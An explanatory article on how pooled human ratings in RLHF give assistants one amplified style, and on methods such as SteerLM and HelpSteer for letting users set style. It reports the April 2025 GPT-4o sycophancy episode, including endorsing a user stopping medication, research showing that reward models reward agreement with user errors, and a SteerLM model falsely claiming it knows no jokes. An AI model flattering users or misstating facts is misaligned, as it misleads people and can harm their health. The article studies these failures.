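# Letting users set an AI assistant's response style instead of training one average style

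## How pooled ratings give an assistant a single style

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. A company has trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In much of this further training, people compare responses and pick the one they think is better, the company pools their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what people picked. This has made assistants much more useful. It has also given each assistant a recognisable style, with a typical length, warmth and number of bullet points, that all users get unless they change it.

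The alternative is to let the user, or the developer who builds a product on the model, set how long, formal or playful the responses should be. The people who rate responses during training can then concentrate on whether a response is right and useful.

A user might ask how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. One reply could be "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." Another could be "Happy to help! Give your egg ten minutes in boiling water, and when the time is up, move it straight into a bowl of cold water. Enjoy!" Both replies give the same correct instructions, but they differ in style, which is how a response is put: its length, tone, formality, formatting, humour and warmth. Substance is what a response says and whether it is correct, complete and useful for the task. A cook with wet hands may want the short reply and a nervous beginner the chatty one, and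 neither is mistaken. A taste dimension is a feature of responses on which informed users differ without any of them being mistaken. Boiling time is not a taste dimension, because "four minutes" would be wrong for everybody who wants a hard yolk.

Style and content are harder to separate than the egg example suggests. If the chatty reply also explained that cold water stops the cooking, the added length would be a change in style, but the explanation would give the reader new information.

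### From ratings to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, divides the usual training into three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further trains the model to imitate example responses. The model learns a style from these examples as well as the skill of following instructions, so whoever writes them influences how the assistant sounds. But good examples are expensive, and a quality like tone has no single correct response to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

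The company collects pairwise ratings. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, said its information was as of a certain date, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. It was more accurate, longer, more cautious and more polite, but the rating records only that the user preferred it.

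The ratings go into a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses so that the assistant can train on the scores. Engineers usually make one by taking a language model, removing its final layer and putting in its place a component that outputs a single number. They fit that number with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

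P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the logistic function of the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 2.2 means 90% do. Conversely, if a share p of choices goes to A, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)). Only gaps matter, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the shares.

The formula has variables for the prompt and the response but none for the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, it therefore treats all raters as if they shared one preference.

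The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the narrow sense: the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses that score highly. Left to run freely, this tends to produce text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With β as the weight of the penalty, the best possible result has a simple form:

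probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(r/β)

A small β lets the trained model move further from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. It uses the same starting objective and the same formula for preferences, so what follows applies to it too.

### What pooling does to a divided taste

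Suppose a company asks many people to compare a terse answer with a long one that is equally correct. In this invented example, 60% of raters like terse answers and choose the terse one 90% of the time. The other 40% like long answers and choose the terse one 10% of the time.

The pooled rate for the terse answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. The true gap is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for the group that prefers terse answers, and about 2.2 in the opposite direction for the other group. The reward model therefore scores terse answers slightly higher, although both groups have strong preferences. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives a similar example, in which two raters have strong and opposite preferences for coffee temperature. Their pooled ratings are near 50% over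 a wide range of temperatures, and a single reward model fits neither rater.

The pooling also can't be undone afterwards. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that once the raters' identities are gone, infinitely many mixtures of people fit the same percentages. If every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the terse answer 58% of the time, the percentages would be the same as those from the two opposing groups.

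If a model gives terse and long answers equally often before training, and β is 0.1, training raises the odds of a terse answer to e^(0.32/0.1), or about 25 to 1. A 58% majority among the ratings becomes about 96% terse answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general rule that, with two possible outputs, training multiplies each one's starting probability by its share of the ratings raised to the power 1/β. The paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is at least 10, which is enough to turn an 80% majority into 99.9999%.

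The result is very sensitive to who happens to be in the pool. The same calculation with other shares of terse-loving raters gives:

| Raters who like terse answers | Pooled choices for terse | Learned reward gap | Terse answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |
| 45% | 46% | −0.16 | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 54% | 0.16 | 83% |
| 60% | 58% | 0.32 | 96% |

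If the share of raters who prefer terse answers rises from 45% to 55%, the assistant goes from giving mostly long answers to mostly terse ones.

These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training only approaches, and they assume a model that starts out terse half the time. If SFT had left the model terse only 10% of the time, the same ratings would raise that to about 74%. Many teams, however, collect several ratings per pair and keep only the majority verdict, which strengthens the tilt toward one style. With five raters drawn at random from the 60/40 pool, the terse answer wins about 68% of the verdicts, and training on those gives 99.8% terse answers.

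Amplifying the majority's preference can be useful. If 58% of raters pick a correct answer over a wrong one because the rest missed the error, a model that gives the correct answer 96% of the time is a good outcome. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that amplification can cancel out individual mistakes, as a vote does. They note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random noise. But amplification also treats differences in taste as mistakes, so it overrides the minority's preferences even when there is no error to correct.

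So it matters how much of raters' actual disagreement comes from differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these by hand and noted the causes, sometimes more than one per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, and outright errors in only 14% and 24%. In one pair, the user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

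The hand-labelled samples were small, and the judgements "too long" and "too much irrelevant content" must often be hard to tell apart. Even so, taste is clearly a large part of what the standard method counts as noise. Zhang and colleagues also found that real reward models do worse than the formula requires. When raters were split, the models they tested scored one response above the other by about as much as when raters agreed. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority verdict did not fix this.

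### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of what can go wrong when user approval shapes one style for everyone is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and users quickly noticed a change. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking for comments on an outline and being told that the material was "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Some reports were more serious, including one listed in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* that ChatGPT had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

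*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two posts about the April update, describes how the company trains its models. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which measure whether responses are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model handled memory and fresh data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of the truth.

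The tests before launch did not stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked fine, and in a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluation and trial results. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the text before every conversation that tells the model how to behave. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered more than one recent update too sycophantic, including the one the company went back to.

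The shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. OpenAI also acknowledged a problem that went beyond the one bad update: with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised users more control, including a choice of several default personalities, which it later added to ChatGPT as a menu.

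The episode involved substance as well as taste. Gushing praise is partly a matter of tone, and some people enjoyed it. Endorsing a decision to stop medication is a failure of substance, and no setting for warmth would make it acceptable. A thumbs-up rates tone and substance together. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how failures of substance can be rewarded. They took factual questions in which the user voices a wrong belief, generated 64 responses that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses then increased agreement with the error on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This is the same amplification as in the terse and long answers, but it affects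 factual accuracy instead of style.

### Steerable pluralism and what it takes for granted

Slocum and colleagues propose a change to the penalty that can stop the assistant from exaggerating the majority's preference. In the worked example, the assistant would then give terse answers 58% of the time, in proportion to the ratings. This is fairer to the minority but does little for individual users, who each get one style or the other at random. The assistant that is terse 96% of the time gives users the style their group favours about 59% of the time on average, while the proportional one does so only 52% of the time. An assistant that asked users which style they wanted and followed their answers would do so close to 100% of the time.

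*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the asking version steerable pluralism, in which a model takes a prompt and a stated attribute and produces a response that faithfully reflects that attribute. The paper also describes distributional pluralism, in which a model matches the spread of answers in a population, and Overton pluralism, in which it presents all the reasonable answers together. Overton pluralism suits a contested moral question but would be absurd for the egg. The paper's attributes are mostly values, cultures and schools of thought, so a setting for length or warmth is a modest case of steerable pluralism. The paper's main worry still applies to such a setting, because somebody has to decide which attributes a user may choose.

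The more dimensions taste has, the more users need to be able to steer the assistant's style. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) observes that a user can be in the minority on formality, detail and manner of communication all at once. The assistant's style is then wrong for that user on all three. If 60% of people agree with the majority on each of three independent dimensions, only about 22% agree with it on all three.

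A company could also try to learn each user's tastes from behaviour. But tastes move about. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that the same person may want different styles in different situations, and that one user's interactions are often too few to learn much from. An explicit setting avoids the guesswork. Developers can build it into the training examples, as a method called SteerLM does, or rely on written instructions. On the rating side, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recommends splitting annotation into separable dimensions, each with its own procedure, and concedes that someone must then decide how much each dimension counts. (A single pooled rating makes that decision too, only without telling anyone.)

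The strategy works only if four assumptions hold:

- Style can be separated from substance. Asking for a shorter or warmer response has to leave its accuracy and usefulness where they were. That is easy for an egg and much less obvious for a diagnosis, where cutting the length may cut a warning.
- Models obey style settings. A user who asks for a hundred words should get about a hundred words, in the twentieth reply as well as the first, and should not get a change of tone thrown in.
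- Ratings become more informative about substance once the style is given. In the Bradley-Terry formula the reward gap between two responses mixes both. If a model writes both to the same setting, the part due to style should shrink and leave the part due to quality, provided that raters do not go on rewarding the style they personally like.
- Users choose settings that suit them. They have to find the control and know what they want from it, and what they enjoy has to be reasonably close to what serves them. The people who tried the April update before its launch liked it.

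## Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning and SteerLM

One way to give a model a style setting is to write the setting into its training text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) did this in *CTRL* by putting a control code, such as "Horror" or "Reviews", before each stretch of training text. They usually chose the code based on where the text came from. Given the opening "A knife", the trained model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the Horror code, and a positive four-star customer review under the Reviews code.

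A code of this kind mostly records where a text came from. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead used ratings of the response itself, on scales such as quality, humour and toxicity. Its method, attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, is SFT on examples labelled with these ratings, so that a user can set the same labels at run time. The researchers, who worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA, offered it as a replacement for RLHF, which in their view reduces many aspects of a response to one score and leaves users unable to adjust any of them.

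### The four steps of SteerLM

The ratings came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people had scored each response on 13 attributes. Dong and colleagues kept seven. They left out attributes such as hate speech and personal information, which they thought nobody should be able to turn up. They converted each score to a whole number from 0 to 9 and joined the seven into a line of text:

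`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

This string describes a response that is very funny, fairly good and not at all toxic.

**Step 1** trains an attribute predictor. This is a language model that reads a prompt x and a response y and writes the label string v. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L₁ = −E Σₜ log P(vₜ | x, y, v₁…vₜ₋₁)

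Here vₜ is the t-th piece of the label string and E is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the predictor gives a high probability to the labels that people chose. The predictor serves as a reward model, but it returns seven scores instead of one.

**Step 2** uses the predictor to label other data, such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has nearly 350,000 conversations and no attribute scores. Dong and colleagues also replaced the human labels in Open Assistant with predicted ones, because some raters are stricter than others and the predictor evens this out. This brings back some of the pooling described earlier, since a user can choose how much humour to get, but the predictor's standard for what counts as funny comes from everybody's ratings together.

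**Step 3** turns the predictor's task around. A fresh copy of the base model sees the prompt and the labels, and learns to write the response:

L₃ = −E Σₜ log P(yₜ | v, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate every example, so developers have to remove the bad ones. If the examples are labeled, developers can keep the bad ones, because the model learns to associate a clumsy answer with a label such as "quality:2". After training, whoever runs the model writes the label string to specify the kind of response they want.

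**Step 4** improves the model by training it on its own responses. Dong and colleagues listed every combination of labels that occurred in the training data and kept those with quality at 9. They drew combinations at random, sampled several responses to each prompt, and had the predictor score them. Then they repeated the training of step 3 on the new responses, using the predictor's scores as labels. These scores may differ from the ones requested. For example, if the prompt requested "humor:7" but the response scored 3, the response is labeled "humor:3" for training.

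The most important idea for style settings is in the sampling rule in step 4, which keeps quality at its maximum because everybody wants a good answer, but lets humour take any value because users differ on it. The developer decides which labels count as substance and which as taste. All seven labels are in the same string, and the method would work the same way if a user asked for "quality:2". Toxicity and violence also varied in step 4, although few people would call them matters of taste.

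The ratings also take less work to collect than comparisons. Each response needs one set of scores, whereas comparing every pair among four to nine responses takes 6 to 36 judgements per prompt.

### How well the first model did

Dong and colleagues tested a model with 43 billion parameters on the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts that range from general knowledge to coding and role-play. They set quality and helpfulness to 9 and all other labels, including humour, to 0, so the scores don't measure how good the model's answers are at other settings.

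GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10 alongside one from ChatGPT 3.5, a leading commercial assistant at the time, trained with RLHF. SteerLM's total score was 104.2% of ChatGPT's. Twelve volunteers with a university education and a coding background then ranked answers from three models without knowing which model had written which. On the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a rating, SteerLM got 1040, ChatGPT 3.5 got 981 and an open model called Guanaco got 977. The 95% confidence intervals for SteerLM (951 to 1126) and ChatGPT (897 to 1070) overlap for most of their length, so in the human test SteerLM may have had a modest lead or none.

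SteerLM's answers were also much longer than ChatGPT's, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,193. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. They think the bias was slight because SteerLM's lead was nearly as large with human judges, but people may favour long answers too. The evaluation also judged SteerLM by an average taste, although the method is meant to let users set their own.

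The ablation, in which the researchers added the method's parts one at a time, is more informative. A model fine-tuned on all of Open Assistant without labels reached 79.7% of ChatGPT 3.5's score. Adding the human labels raised this to 96.2%. Further training on the 3,400 best examples raised it to 98.1%, using the predictor's labels to 102.7%, and adding the extra datasets to 103.7%. Step 4 added only another half a point. So most of the improvement came from telling the model which examples were good. Dong and colleagues credit the quality label above all, though they did not test it without the other six. The result is good evidence for labelling substance, but it doesn't show whether the style labels helped.

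The researchers demonstrated steering itself in two small tests. For toxicity, they gave SteerLM the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful output, then scored its replies with Perspective, a Google service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Toxicity setting | Average toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, no setting | 0.066 |

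The scores rise with the setting, so the label has some effect. But going from the lowest setting to the highest raises the average by only 0.04, and the model is still mild on average at its most toxic setting. Dong and colleagues suggest using the setting for video game villains and for safety testing. They also acknowledge that malicious users could exploit it, and propose that developers give users access to only some of the labels unless a user shows an acceptable reason for needing more.

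There were only two prompts for humour. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model gave a plain list of activities at humour settings from 0 to 3. At 6 it added a remark about brushing your teeth and going to bed on time, and at 9 it answered, "By spending it with you, of course!" When asked to tell a joke, it answered "I don't know any jokes" at 6 or below and told one at 9.

Dong and colleagues present this reply as useful for a chatbot that has to stay formal. The reply is also false, since the same model tells a joke when the setting is raised, and it refuses what the user asked for. This is a side effect, a change that the style setting caused and the user did not request. The training objective suggests why. The model learns which responses tend to carry the label "humor:3", rather than learning to treat the label as an instruction to answer the same question more soberly.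 A low-humour response to a request for a joke probably contains no joke. Wherever style and substance are correlated in the training data, a label for one will also affect the other.

### HelpSteer and the attributes of a helpful answer

Open Assistant's labels include humour and creativity, which suit a story better than a business summary, and models trained on the labels still produced factual errors, oversimplification and padding. To address these problems, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected new ratings from about 200 annotators in the United States, who scored 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

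Of these, complexity and verbosity are the closest to matters of taste. Under the guidelines, annotators were to judge verbosity by what the prompt called for, not just by length, so two responses of the same length could get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, a one-word "yes" is succinct, while a "yes" that restates the question and adds an explanation is verbose.

A year later Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had annotators score new responses on the same five attributes, which produced one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined for disagreements. (To get a wider range of styles, the researchers wrote some of the responses with a SteerLM model on random settings.) The correlations with helpfulness show how far annotators' overall judgement moved with each attribute:

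| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness correlated very strongly with correctness and hardly at all with verbosity. In Open Assistant, humour had a correlation of −0.10 with quality. These figures suggest that raters can judge substance separately from style, at least when they are trained and asked for separate scores.

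But a correlation near zero can also arise when half the annotators like long answers and half dislike them, because their preferences cancel out in the average, as with the terse and long answers in the worked example. Length was a common cause of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues excluded about half of all annotations when they cleaned the data. They used up to five annotators per response, kept the three who agreed most, and dropped responses whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. They recognise that some differences among annotators come from personal preference. This cleaning makes the dataset better for learning what is correct, but worse for learning how tastes differ.

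The annotators also agreed less about style than about correctness, so a style label such as "complexity:3" is a noisy training target. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 0.79 for correctness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity.

### Style labels and accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Open Assistant conversations with both the old and the new labels. They simplified SteerLM by dropping step 4, which had improved results little, and by having the predictor output numbers directly. On MT Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10, the model scored 7.54. A version trained with RLHF on public data scored 7.21 and used almost five times as much computing time. Twelve volunteers comparing the two models' answers preferred SteerLM's 63% of the time.

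The researchers then retrained the model, leaving out one label at a time. TruthfulQA, in the middle column, is a multiple-choice test of factual accuracy, scored from 0 to 1.

| Label removed | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 1,170 |
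| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 1,022 |
| All labels | 6.29 | 0.493 | 604 |

Removing the verbosity label lowered accuracy more than removing the correctness label did. The strategy would lead us to expect this, because labeling verbosity means the other labels don't also have to account for it, so the model can learn more clearly what a correct response looks like. This is the most direct support in this line of work for the assumption that training benefits from separating style and substance, but it is weak because the differences are a few hundredths and the table gives no error margins. Removing the coherence or complexity label also lowered accuracy more than removing the correctness label did, which suggests that much of the pattern could be noise.

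Accuracy rose when the helpfulness label was missing, though this difference was also small. Wang and colleagues conclude that training for helpfulness alone, as most RLHF does, may leave a model less correct than it could be. That is consistent with the problems with thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update.

The steering demonstration varied the two style labels, verbosity and complexity. As the researchers turned up verbosity, mean length rose from 422 to 1,125 characters, a difference users would notice. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1, although the setting's lowest value is meant for children and its highest for experts. The standard formula behind these grades uses sentence and word length, which are a crude measure of complexity, but a user who asked for an explanation suitable for a child could reasonably find the result too difficult.

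In the example given for complexity, the content also changes. Asked what gravity is, the model at a low setting described a force that keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides. At a high setting, it added that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime. An expert would want that, but it adds physics rather than rewording the same facts. Steerability means following a setting without changing anything else. Wang and colleagues measured only whether length and reading level followed their settings, and did not report whether accuracy changed.

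### SteerLM 2.0 and outputs that ignore their labels

Nothing in step 3 checks whether a new response matches the labels requested. The model imitates responses labelled "verbosity:1", but if it then writes a long answer under that label, no penalty follows. Wang and colleagues designed SteerLM 2.0 to close this gap. They began by working out what a perfectly obedient model would do. For a prompt x, labels a and a response y, Bayes' rule gives

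P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) × P(y | x)

The last factor is how likely an ordinary model without labels is to write the response. The factor before it is how likely the predictor is to give that response the requested labels. Suppose an ordinary model writes a short answer half the time and a long one half the time, and the predictor gives the short answer a 60% chance of earning "verbosity:1" and the long one 20%. The products are 0.3 and 0.1, so a model asked for "verbosity:1" should give the short answer 75% of the time. The formula resembles the one for RLHF, except that the requested labels replace a single reward for all users.

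To train towards this target, the researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt from the original SteerLM model. Each response i gets a weight wᵢ, its share under the target, and a weight bᵢ, its share under the model as it currently stands. Both sets of weights correct for how often the original model produces each response, and each set adds up to 1. The update follows the gradient

∇L = −Σᵢ (wᵢ − bᵢ) ∇ log Q(yᵢ | a, x)

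where Q is the model in training. If Q currently gives the short and the long answer equally often, and the sample contains one of each, the short one has a difference of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and becomes more likely. The long one has −0.25 and becomes less likely. When the model's shares match the target, the update is zero.

The mathematics applies to any combination of labels, but Wang and colleagues trained on only one, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. They wanted a single default that gave the best general-purpose answers, and found that middling values for complexity and verbosity worked better than the maximum. The published tests compare the model at this default with models trained by other methods, but don't measure how well SteerLM 2.0 follows any other setting.

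All the methods in the comparison used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and DPO is the direct preference optimization described earlier. AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, and Arena Hard also test helpfulness. Higher scores are better on all the tests.

| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
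| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench but below the model with SFT alone on the other three tests, although the gap on Arena Hard is well within the margin of error. The researchers had also used MT Bench to choose which versions of their models to keep, so the lead there is less impressive. They suggest that SteerLM does well on MT Bench because the questions contain several requirements at once, and comparing ten similar responses teaches a model to get small details right. These results give a developer no strong reason to choose SteerLM over PPO or DPO for quality alone, so the argument for it has to depend on the settings it offers.

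For PPO and for a second round of DPO, the researchers combined the reward model's five scores into one: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. Verbosity and complexity got no weight. The researchers chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on a test for reward models, so the style scores apparently added little once the other three were known. This is a simple way to reward only substance, but it doesn't tell the reward model which style a user requested. The developer sets the weights, whereas some other methods let the user set them.

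### A reimplementation that broke down

The results so far come from the group that invented SteerLM. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, built their own version of SteerLM to compare with a method that uses words as labels. The label for a good response was "Harmless and very helpful" in the word-based method and "harmful:0,helpful:2" in the SteerLM version. Both started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter model and used labels from GPT-3.5.

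With worded labels, the share of responses in the best category rose by 49% and the share of harmful ones fell by half. The SteerLM version also became less harmful, but it did so by declining to answer or writing about something else, which made it less helpful. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a reference model, became very large, which is a sign of degenerate text. When one user asked what to put in a sister's shampoo bottle as a prank, this version replied at length that "your sister is not actually a person who is living in the world".

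This was not a fair test of SteerLM as NVIDIA built it, because Abadal Lloret and colleagues had no trained attribute predictor, used a far smaller model, and ran 20 rounds of sampling and retraining instead of the original's one. They also left out the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the HelpSteer model, by contrast, SteerLM had the lowest perplexity of the models compared. Still, the only intended difference between the two versions was the form of the label, and the version with worded labels held up under the same conditions. A likely explanation is that pretraining has already taught the model something about what "very helpful" means, while it has to learn the meaning of "helpful:2" from scratch. A small model may not learn this before repeated training on its own output degrades it.

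### What NVIDIA's later models kept

In NVIDIA's tutorial for developers, *Model Alignment by SteerLM Method*, the developer fills in nine numbers from 0 to 4, such as "humor: 0" and "verbosity: 4", and the software adds them to the prompt as a label string. The tutorial also includes a newer recipe for reward models that uses only one of HelpSteer2's five attributes, helpfulness. It trains on the helpfulness score first and then on pairwise preferences, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats all raters as one person.

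The user controls in NVIDIA's more recent Nemotron models govern how much the model reasons before it answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a switch that turns reasoning off, which the developers created by deleting the reasoning from a random 10% of training examples. They also cut the reasoning short in 3% of examples so that the model could learn to answer from unfinished reasoning. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that a user can then set a maximum length for the reasoning. When the model reaches that limit, the software inserts a marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its answer from the reasoning so far.

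NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) adds a medium-effort mode to the larger of its two models. The developers included examples of this mode in SFT, then adjusted rewards for length during reinforcement learning. This combines SteerLM's basic idea, learning a setting from marked examples, with the enforcement SteerLM lacked. Reasoning length is also easier to enforce than humour, because a program can count it. Medium effort uses about 2.2 times fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than regular effort and lowers accuracy by about 9%. Users of such a control give up some substance for speed, whereas a style setting should leave the substance intact.

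For chat quality, the developers used RLHF to train a separate copy of the larger model, called the alignment teacher, and then trained the released model to imitate it. During the teacher's training, a reward model compared each response with one from a fixed competitor and scored it on several written rubrics, and the developers averaged these scores into a single reward. Training therefore still uses separate scores, but the user gets one learned style. The controls that *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes do not include the numeric settings for humour and verbosity. One probable reason is that users of current models can ask in plain words for a short answer without jokes, and need no special label.

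## Numeric controls over rewards, outputs and internal states

Current models will usually give a short answer when asked, but the word "short" doesn't specify a length. Adding a level to the request helps very little. Researchers tested this for *DIAL* (2026) with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They asked it to work a theme, such as Shakespeare, into its answers at a level from 0 ("ignore it") to 2 ("as strongly as possible"). Other language models scored the answers from 0 to 2 for how much of the theme came through. Raising the level from 0.5 to 2 increased the score by only 0.15 to 0.20. Replacing the numbers with phrases from "very slightly" to "extremely" worked about as badly.

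SteerLM taught the model what its numbers meant by including them in the training text. Other methods apply a number to the training reward, to the model's next-word probabilities, or to the values it computes internally as it writes.

### Weights over several rewards

RLHF normally gives each response one score. A developer can instead use several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for verbosity, and let the user decide how much each one counts:

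R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r₁ is the score from the first reward model and w₁ is the weight the user puts on it. Suppose a long answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 8 for verbosity, and a short answer scores 7 and 3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the totals are 12.0 and 7.4, so the long answer ranks higher. Changing the verbosity weight to −0.6 makes the totals 2.4 and 3.8, so the short answer ranks higher.

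Running RLHF separately for every set of reward weights would take far too much compute. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed training one model per reward and then averaging the models' parameters. For two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, a user who weights the rewards 0.7 and 0.3 gets a model with parameters 0.7θ₁ + 0.3θ₂. Two training runs therefore cover every mixture of two rewards, but the developer has to store a full model for each reward and compute a new average whenever a user changes the weights.

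*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) needed only one model. As in SteerLM, the researchers fine-tuned it with each response's scores in the prompt, here from several separate reward models. They then had the model generate new examples with every requested score but one at its maximum, and discarded responses that did poorly on all the rewards. A user gives weights that add up to 1, and a rule turns them into requested scores. With two rewards, a weight of 0.5 or more requests the highest score in the training data, and a weight of 0.2 requests a score 40% of the way from the lowest to the highest. On pairs such as humour and helpfulness, the method gave better combinations of scores than rewarded soups, and it took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning with several rewards.

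Requesting exact scores can fail when no response could earn them. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a SteerLM user who wants a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. Such a summary may not exist, and the model's behaviour is then hard to predict. The paper's method, Directional Preference Alignment, puts the weight for each attribute in the prompt instead of target scores. During training, the model writes several responses under randomly chosen weights and trains on the one with the highest weighted total. Some response always has the highest total, so no setting is impossible to meet. The researchers report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way let users trade helpfulness against verbosity and stayed competitive with direct preference optimization.

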